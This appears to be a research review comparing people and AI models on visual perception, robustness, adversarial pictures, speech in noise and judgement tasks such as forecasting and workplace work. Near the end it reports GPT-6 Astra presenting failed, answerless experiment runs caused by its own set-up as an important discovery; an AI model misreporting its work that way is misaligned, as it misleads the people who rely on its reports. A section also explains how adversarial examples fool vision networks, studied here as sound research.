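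Other pictures require the viewer to see a whole in scattered parts, such as a word formed by the trees and shadows of a landscape. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on hidden words, animals and faces of this kind. The models recognised 19% on average, while seven people recognised 66% of a sample. The gap was wider for single hidden words, of which people read 83% and the best model 8%. But when animals were reduced to sparse black and white patches, the best model recognised 88% and people 71%. Pu and colleagues suggest that removing the texture may make an animal's outline easier for a model to pick out.

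### More reasoning and better tools

Developers can let a model write out more reasoning before it answers, which costs more and takes longer. In Humanity's First Exam, this helped a great deal with text and symbols but little with pictures. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from its low setting to its high setting raised the share of families it got entirely right from 55% to 98% in mathematics, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Averaged across the 18 models, more reasoning added 30 points in logical deduction and 2 points in counting objects.

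In ActiveVision, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum made each answer cost nearly 100 times as much, and the model solved seven more of the 85 pictures. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate when its answers cost 31 times as much.

The likely reason is that most of the reasoning happens in words, after the encoder has processed the image. A person who thinks harder about how many sheep are in a photograph also looks at it again, whereas a model that has mistaken two sheep for one can recheck its addition many times and still get the wrong total. Extra reasoning can still help with vision. GPT-6.2 Astra got 84% of the vision families entirely right at its low setting and 90% at its highest.

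A model that can write and run programs, called a coding agent, can use them to look at a picture again. It can cut out a corner, enlarge it and feed it back through the encoder, or have a program measure the picture directly. Kimi (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot's announcement of a new model, lists scores with and without the programming language Python on ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about pictures. Given five tries, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% and 35%.

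The same announcement gives new scores on the test by Chen and colleagues. Using Python, Claude Fable 5 reached 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9%, not far below the adults' 94.1%. The best score in January was 49.7%, by a model without tools, so the rise comes partly from better models and partly from the tools.

Zhang and colleagues ran three coding agents on ActiveVision. One based on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7% of the pictures, one based on GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and one based on Claude Fable 5 solved 50.6%. They did best at comparing shapes, because a program can cut out two shapes and measure them. They still struggled to follow paths, solving 3, 1 and 10 of 25 pictures respectively, and none ever correctly counted the separate loops in a tangle. Each picture took them 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63. People answered the same questions in about half a minute.

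One failure shows what goes wrong. An agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads and strands lying on cobblestones. For a connected network that lies flat, there is a formula:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which makes 10 areas. The agent wrote a program to find the beads and strands by colour, but the cracks between the cobblestones interfered with the detection, and the program found only 67 strands and 56 beads. The agent applied the formula correctly to these counts and answered 12.

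In another picture, an agent's program mistook a shadowed part of a hedge for a path through a maze. The agent drew the route on the picture, looked at it, and concluded that the route never crossed a hedge. A person looking at the drawing would probably have noticed the mistake. Checking a program's output against a picture also requires perception, so an agent that perceives poorly may accept a wrong result.

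### How fair the tests are to the models

These tests were filtered to favour questions that people can answer and models find hard. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models had got it wrong at least once, and they discarded the whole family of questions if fewer than three out of four people had solved the original. Su and colleagues required all three people who tried a question to get it right, and then removed questions that models found easy.

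Building a test from questions that people get right and a model gets wrong can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model gets 100 questions wrong, and the person gets about 90 of those right. On a test made of those 90 questions, the person would score 100% and the model zero, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

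The real procedures were milder than this. Of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam, 16 came out after question collection had ended, so the researchers could not write questions around those models' mistakes. The tested models' answers did have some influence later, when the researchers checked the questions for flaws and dropped one variant from each family. ActiveVision is the least affected, because a program generated its pictures and the researchers did not select them by whether models failed, though they did choose tasks they expected to defeat an observer who looks only once. None of the scores estimates how often a model misreads an everyday photograph.

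The evidence for the comparison with people is also thin. ActiveVision had three human participants and GestaltBench had seven. Chen and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than three-year-olds and about 20 points worse than six-year-olds, but the children all came from one school and answered only 20 questions, so the gap is about four questions. People score 100% on HumanSightBench because of how the questions were chosen. Even so, it is surprising that three people each counted 106 rings in under a minute, since they would have had to count nearly two rings a second unless the layout allowed a shortcut.

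Humanity's First Exam gives the least support to the idea that people are simply better. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions that survived the selection. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try at the full set, but the comparison is not exact because the full set included variants that people never attempted. The people worked without calculators or any way to copy text, and some of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

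The exam also does not show that people are more consistent. All four people answered correctly on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was right four times out of four on 97.5% of the full set. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first comes from four different people and the second from one model asked four times. The researchers did not measure how often one person would get all sixteen attempts at a family right.

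In late 2026, people therefore still do better than the best models when a picture contains many similar things that each need a separate look, when they have to follow one line among several, and when the parts make sense only as a whole. They are probably also better at noticing that an answer does not fit the picture. The best models do about as well as a person or better at naming what is in a picture or answering one easy question about it.

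There are at least two explanations for this. Zhang and colleagues think that models lack active observation. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to language, arguing that a model turns a shape into something like a verbal description and loses the exact curve of a line or edge. Both could be true, and both fit the findings that more reasoning helps little while cropping and measuring help, so the scores don't show which matters more.

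### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released both of these models in 2026, a few months apart. The table compares them on the two tests that included both.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's First Exam, single try | 87.2% | 96.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all sixteen attempts at a family | 54.2% | 83.4% |
| HumanSightBench, all questions, within three tries | 37.2% | 65.6% |
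| HumanSightBench, tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| HumanSightBench, recognising contours | 24.6% | 68.9% |
| HumanSightBench, counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

On Humanity's First Exam, the share of wrong answers on a single try fell by three quarters, from 12.8% to 3.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since lowered it to 2.2%. Line tracing improved even more, from 7 questions solved by GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 by GPT-6 Astra, though this result rests on only 25 questions. Counting improved much less, from 14 of 131 questions solved to 36.

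The HumanSightBench figures may exaggerate the progress. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used to remove easy questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, the test would contain fewer questions it could answer, and its score would be unfairly low. This is less of a problem with Humanity's First Exam, because neither model was on the panel that the researchers used while collecting questions. The newer model is far ahead on that test too.

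A model can improve rapidly in other respects without learning to count. OpenAI reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Newer models have sometimes got worse at perception. In GestaltBench, GPT-5.1 recognised 22% of the hidden targets, while the later GPT-5.5 recognised only 16%. On animals drawn in typed characters, the score fell from 45% to 1%. GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model that Pu and colleagues tested, so later models may have reversed the decline.

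The same caution applies to ActiveVision. Its best score without tools, 10.6%, comes from a model older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Line tracing is among the abilities that have improved most since then, so current models would probably do better on the ropes and mazes. The weak counting results are harder to dismiss, because they include GPT-6 Astra and date from November 2026. An engineer who wants a machine to count pallets in a crowded warehouse should test it on pictures of that warehouse, including some in which one pallet partly hides another.

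## Recognising things in unfamiliar conditions

A model that counts pallets correctly in a warehouse in June may miscount them in December, when the sun is low and the supplier has switched from clear wrapping film to blue. A distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. A worker who has never seen blue film can still count the pallets easily.

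In 2018, people were much better than image-recognition programs at recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions. The best programs have since matched or overtaken people on pictures of single objects. People still seem better at following speech in noise, and nobody has good measurements of how people and programs compare on extremely rare events.

### Shortcuts

Training strengthens whatever leads a network to the right answer. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by responding to the grass, but it will then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of machine learning to this one problem, and adds that it is also familiar to psychologists and teachers. A student who memorises old exam answers, for example, takes a similar shortcut.

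An ordinary test won't reveal that a system is using grass as a shortcut for recognising cows, because engineers usually test it on pictures set aside from the same collection, where the cows also stand on grass. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) points out for collections with similar backgrounds.

Texture is another common shortcut. To measure it, researchers make pictures in which two cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and count which cue the answer follows:

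shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

Shape bias is measured with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. If a network names the shape in 30 pictures, the texture in 90 and something else in 80, its shape bias is 25%, because the 80 other answers aren't counted. People mostly go by shape, but *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, goes by texture in 70–80% of such pictures.

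This measure of shape bias is less precise than it looks. In that paper, removing the borrowed texture from the background while keeping it on the object increased ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as special training had increased that of other networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which the borrowed "texture" contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from.

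Still, the preference for texture seems real, and training can reduce it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision encoders still rely more on texture, while encoders trained with language rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar result from training that imitates how a child's eyesight develops, starting with blurred, faint pictures.

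### Distorted and unusual pictures, 2018 to 2021

Much of this research starts from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways, including blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. On clean photographs, the later network ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. On the damaged ones it made about 77% as many. Much of the improvement therefore did not carry over to damaged photographs.

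In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues tested how well networks recognise objects in unusual positions and surroundings. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. On the resulting 50,000 photographs, the networks performed 40–45% worse than on other tests. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that many photographs contained several objects, so a network could lose a mark for naming the wrong one. Isolating the intended object recovered about 10–15% of the loss, but the drop was still large.

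Neither test compared the networks with people. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared them on twelve kinds of distortion. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. They did about as well as three leading networks when only the colours changed, better on every other distortion, and much better on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

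The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion was better than people at recognising pictures with that distortion. But a network trained on pictures speckled with random black and white dots did no better than chance, about 6% correct, on pictures with a different type of random noise that looks much the same to a person.

Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models now matched or beat people on most of the sets. The largest gains came from training on more pictures, up to 940 million instead of about one million. This left open whether the models had learned to handle unfamiliar conditions or had just seen more blur and noise in training.

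### Where the gap has closed

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. Image collections gathered from the web contain plenty of foggy, blurred and badly compressed photographs, so models trained on these collections are now familiar with the kinds of distortion in ImageNet-C. The researchers therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. Nineteen people saw each picture for two and a half seconds and chose from 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people, for the model with the best overall score (a vision network called EVA) and for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 general model.

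| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures in matching colours | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Picture redrawn as short vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Strips shifted sideways, colours misaligned | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
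| Covered with patches of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

EVA matches the average person on two distortions and does better on the other four. Part of its lead may come from using the background as a shortcut. At the highest severity, patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that models identify it from small bits of background. That is a real ability, but it would not help with an object in an unexpected place.

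Objects in unusual poses remained difficult for machines for longer. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that people excelled at recognising them, while nearly all the models tested did badly, except Google's Gemini 1.5. People given only a brief look did no better than the networks. Many earlier experiments deliberately let people look for only a fifth of a second, to make the comparison fair to networks that process a picture in one pass. Those scores therefore understate how well people do when they can take a second look.

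Current models also do well when they can't use texture. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes. Ten people had averaged 72% correct on the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment, and 34 of the models did better.

The newest models still lose accuracy on some less familiar material. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports scores on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding, in a standard version and in one meant to differ from the examples used to train the paper's own models. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% on the standard version to 80.6% on the other, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. These commercial models took both versions without practice, so their scores may have fallen because the second version is harder rather than less familiar.

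### Failing on the same pictures

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make entirely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with how often the two agree, meaning that both are right about a picture or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will agree often by chance alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is:

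expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose a person and a machine each get 90 of 100 pictures right. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The table shows how κ depends on the number of pictures that both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ | Machine's ten mistakes that the person would get right |
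|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows one reason why κ matters even when accuracy is equal. A person who checks every picture can correct most of the machine's mistakes if κ is near zero, and none if it is 1. But a low κ also makes the machine's failures harder to foresee. People tend to assume that a machine will cope with a scene they find easy, but at a κ of zero it is no more likely to get those scenes right than any others.

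In the 2020 experiments, κ between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. Models have since become more accurate, but their mistakes have not become much more like people's. On LAION-C, κ between models and people was at most about 0.45.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared errors at matched levels of difficulty, measured by the drop in human accuracy. They found that vision-language models came closest to people overall, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. On their silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found four models, led by Claude Opus 4.6, whose agreement with people was at least as high as the average between two people (κ = 0.489). The other 30 models that beat people on accuracy had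 lower agreement.

Such rankings are uncertain. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated that even with 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty around κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap reported between people and machines. They conclude that the gap is probably real but that many differences between models are not. The uncertainty is greater with 80 silhouettes.

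Unequal accuracy also limits κ. If a machine gets 95% right and a person 70%, κ cannot exceed 0.22, even if the person gets every picture wrong that the machine does. A very accurate model can therefore score low just because it makes few mistakes. However, there is other evidence that models use pictures differently from people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds that recent models make fewer errors of every kind when describing scenes, but sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

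### Pictures altered to deceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker pushes the network towards a wrong answer. A small colour picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too slight to see can add up to a large effect. For example, a network can label an altered picture of a school bus "ostrich" even though a person still sees a bus.

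Solid objects can also be designed to fool a network. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles. A high score on randomly distorted pictures is little evidence that a network can resist such attacks, because the score is an average and an attacker looks for the worst case.

One defence is to train networks on pictures altered to fool them. Geirhos and colleagues tested such networks in 2021 and found that they relied more on shape, as people do, but coped worse with ordinary damage to pictures. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

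*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples to optical illusions, which also exploit habits that normally help perception. Some adversarial examples affect people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), researchers altered pictures to fool neural networks, then showed them to people very briefly. People made more mistakes than when the same pattern was added upside down, so noise alone did not explain the effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the fall in human accuracy at about 10% when people viewed the pictures for 60 to 70 milliseconds. These results are weak evidence about how people perform when they have time to look properly.

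Conversely, in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, but the target model still identified every one correctly. A second program, standing in for human viewers, was right on only about 49% of one set. Only five people were tested directly, but their results were consistent with this.

### One voice among several

At a noisy party, a person can follow one speaker and ignore the rest. *Advances in Speech Separation* (2025) describes how attention uses cues such as pitch and location to strengthen the brain's response to the chosen voice, and how brain activity synchronises with the rhythm of that voice's syllables.

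A machine needs a way to identify which voice to follow. The system in *Thinking in cocktail party* (2025) first receives a three-second sample of the target speaker's voice. It then works out how many people are speaking and when, scores each voice for similarity to the sample, and transcribes the closest match.

Engineers score transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) recorded casual group chats in rooms where several conversations were going on at once. Basic systems using only sound had error rates above 100%. Adding video improved the results by 50%, but many errors remained. These systems were starting points for a competition, so the best entries presumably did better.

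In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), people transcribed nearly everything correctly at a moderate level of background noise, while a leading speech recogniser got less than half right and often produced phrases nobody had said. The researchers had looked for sounds that are easy for people and hard for machines, so the gap in everyday use is probably smaller. Speech recognition may also have improved since 2025. On the available evidence, people still do better when voices overlap.

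### Fog, distraction and rare events

People fail in unfamiliar conditions too. Drivers misjudge distances in fog, overlook pedestrians in the dark and look at their phones. A machine only has to do better than the person it replaces, and engineers can train it on whatever conditions it handles badly. For example, Li and colleagues trained one model on more than 336,000 pictures to which they had applied their own distortions. Its accuracy on pictures redrawn as vertical lines rose from 51% to 94%, and from 19% to 90% at the highest severity. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed.

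They did this to find out how much usable information the distorted pictures still contained, and did not recommend it as a general remedy. They think the model probably relied on cues that people would not use. Such training also works only if engineers know the distortion in advance, and the 2018 experiment with two kinds of noise shows what can happen when they don't. Models trained on much broader data do better, since several beat people on LAION-C without training on its distortions. So the reply is largely right about common conditions and ones that resemble them.

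Collecting more pictures helps much less with rare events. Barbu and colleagues argue that larger collections are not enough, partly because performance tends to rise only with the logarithm of their size. If going from one million pictures to ten million adds five points of accuracy, the next five points take another 90 million. An event that occurs in one picture in a billion will probably be missing from all 100 million.

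Each kind of rare event matters little by itself, but there are very many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event on the road, such as a flooded underpass or a sofa falling off a lorry, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million kilometres on average. It will meet one of them about every 10,000 kilometres. If engineers add training examples for a hundred kinds, the car will still meet one of the others about every 10,100 kilometres.

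That calculation assumes that practice with one kind of event does not help with others. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that people do carry over what they have learned, since someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade. LAION-C suggests that large models now do this too, at least for distorted pictures of familiar objects. It is hard to measure whether they do it as well as people on a real road, because each kind of rare event happens too few times to compare success rates.

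## Judgement: predicting outcomes and deciding what matters

A driver who sees a sofa sliding off a lorry has to predict where it will land and decide whether swerving round it is worth the danger to a cyclist in the next lane. Fitts's group would have called both of these judgement, but only the prediction is easy to test, by checking it against where the sofa lands. Nothing that happens afterwards shows how much danger to the cyclist was acceptable.

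Simple formulas have matched or beaten experts at many kinds of prediction since the 1950s, and the best AI systems are now about as accurate as expert forecasters on questions about world events. People are still better at deciding what matters in open-ended work, though that gap is shrinking. Whether they are better at deciding when to use force is disputed, and part of the dispute is not about ability.

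### Experts and formulas

Fitts's group had no machine to compare with people at judgement, but the psychologist Paul Meehl found that a formula worked out with pencil and paper was enough. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he gathered about twenty studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would do well at college, who would break parole or which psychiatric patients would recover. The experts relied on experience and impressions, while the formula added up a few recorded facts, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

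By 1996 there were 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, and Grove and Meehl reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula had almost always equalled or beaten the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in only 6–16%, with the rest near ties. A separate review of 67 studies of mental health predictions found that formulas were 13% more accurate in its most rigorous sample.

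An advantage of 10% is modest. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, so even a tie is a reason to use one.

Much of the advantage comes from consistency. A parole officer may take a prisoner's work record seriously on Monday and hardly notice it on Friday, after a bad week with some other parolee who had a steady job. A formula gives the work record the same weight every time. Suppose that each of the officer's ratings consists of a rule he generally follows plus random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

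accuracy of the officer = accuracy of his rule × his consistency

Accuracy here means correlation with the outcome, and consistency means correlation between the officer's ratings and his own rule. If the rule has an accuracy of 0.50 and his consistency is 0.80, his accuracy is 0.40. A formula that copied his rule would therefore be more accurate than he is, even though it would contain only what he already knew.

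The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this idea in 1970, using the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used a personality test to decide whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's answers. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

Formulas usually have better weights too, because researchers fit them to many cases with known outcomes. Clinicians often never learn what happened to a patient, and they tend to remember the striking cases. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included a clinical interview. A vivid conversation may distract experts from duller facts that predict better.

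Someone still has to supply the facts that a formula combines, and an expert may be the only person who can. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn reported on three pathologists who had examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived. They also rated particular features of each biopsy, and a formula that combined those ratings did predict survival, so they had perceived the right things but combined them badly in their overall ratings.

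Statistics about groups are relevant to decisions about individuals. Clinicians often object that they have no bearing on the individual patient, but few would apply this objection to their own surgery. A person choosing between an operation that kills 1% of patients and one that kills 20% will want the first, even though he will have the operation only once.

### When a person knows something the formula lacks

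Meehl himself described the best reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will keep the professor at home. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the formula's weights, or even to be included as a variable.

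In practice, people think they have found a good reason to overrule a formula much more often than they really have. Suppose a formula that answers yes or no is right in 80% of cases, and an expert overrules it in a tenth of them. If she picks those cases no better than at random, she reverses four correct answers for every wrong one, and overall accuracy falls to 74%. Accuracy stays at 80% only if the formula is wrong in half of the cases she overrules, compared with a fifth of all cases.

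Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied many such decisions in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Fifteen companies had introduced a test that sorted applicants for low-skilled service jobs by how well they were likely to do, but managers could still hire a person with a low score over one with a high score. The managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with recruits who left sooner, which suggests that they were not generally noticing something useful that the test had missed.

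Judges in the United States also have to choose whether to follow a program when it recommends releasing or detaining a defendant before trial. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the program when they overruled it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it, presumably because they had useful information and knew which parts of it to trust. Some people can therefore spot a real exception, but letting everyone overrule a program will mostly do harm unless they can do so only for facts as plain as a broken leg.

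### Forecasting world events

A formula like Meehl's needs the same few facts about every case, so it can't help predict whether a particular government will fall by March. Language models can attempt such questions because they can search the news and use whatever they find, including facts that matter only in that case.

Researchers often score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, averaged over many questions:

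Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench. According to the research group Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the others from databases of figures such as share prices. The test compares models with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that, after an adjustment for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, scored 0.101. Lower scores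 are better.

By July 2026 superforecasters had probably lost their lead over machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because many are about unprecedented events. Questions from databases favour a machine that can look up long runs of past figures.

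Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), also from Good Judgment, says that the people answered many questions in a hurry and that the machines have since answered different ones. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable every year and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

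Scores on the market questions are also hard to interpret because forecasters receive the current market price with each question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared their forecasts with that price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August, 442 had done worse than the price and none had reliably done better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have scored very well, so near-equal scores on these questions are weak evidence of equal judgement.

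A machine can improve a market's forecasts even when it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market consensus on a harder set of questions, but averaging the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. The system must therefore have used some evidence that the market price did not fully reflect.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest called FutureEval, in which a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The score is based on logarithms. For a yes-or-no question it is:

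score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / people's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the people did better. The table gives the average score, with a rough translation, for each season in which Metaculus compared the teams.

| Season | Bots' average score against the people | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the people |
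|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap between the human and bot teams is so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.935). That does not prove the teams are equal. The spring data, reported in *FutureEval Spring Results*, were compatible with anything from a human lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. Individual rankings favour people a little more than the team comparison does. In the summer, four of the ten human experts beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places. However, the change since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck.

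Metaculus had been sceptical until then. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its summary of the evidence up to May, treats most earlier claims that machines had equalled people as unreliable because they were based on questions that had already been resolved, so a search could find the answers. It also cites an experiment in which help from a language model made 991 people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Expert forecasters can use such models too, so a contest between people and machines may now partly compare people using models with models working alone.

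Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, has also changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best people. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he judged that the models were close, and noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public Metaculus tournament that was still running. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) goes further, and repeats a company founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such accounts are poor evidence because founders whose programs lost money have less reason to publicize their results. The FutureEval scores are much better evidence, and they show no reliable lead for either people or AI.

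### Deciding what matters at work

Forecasters only have to answer the question they are given, but much professional work consists of choosing the question, deciding which findings deserve attention, and noticing when the usual procedure doesn't suit the case. An editor uses this kind of judgement to cut a true but distracting paragraph, and an air traffic controller uses it to let a plane that is short of fuel land out of turn.

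Such decisions rarely have an answer key, and people often disagree about them. In a study published by Kevin Clancy and colleagues in 1981, 208 US federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical criminal cases and were unanimous on whether to send the offender to prison in only three. Researchers comparing people with machines on these decisions therefore have to choose whose standard to use.

Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their daily work and graded the results by hand, as they would grade an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short reports. Each model had one attempt and no help, but it had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

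Epoch tested six models again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the points and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model review its own draft may not help much.

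*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what those models could do. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put so much into a chart that its point was hard to see.

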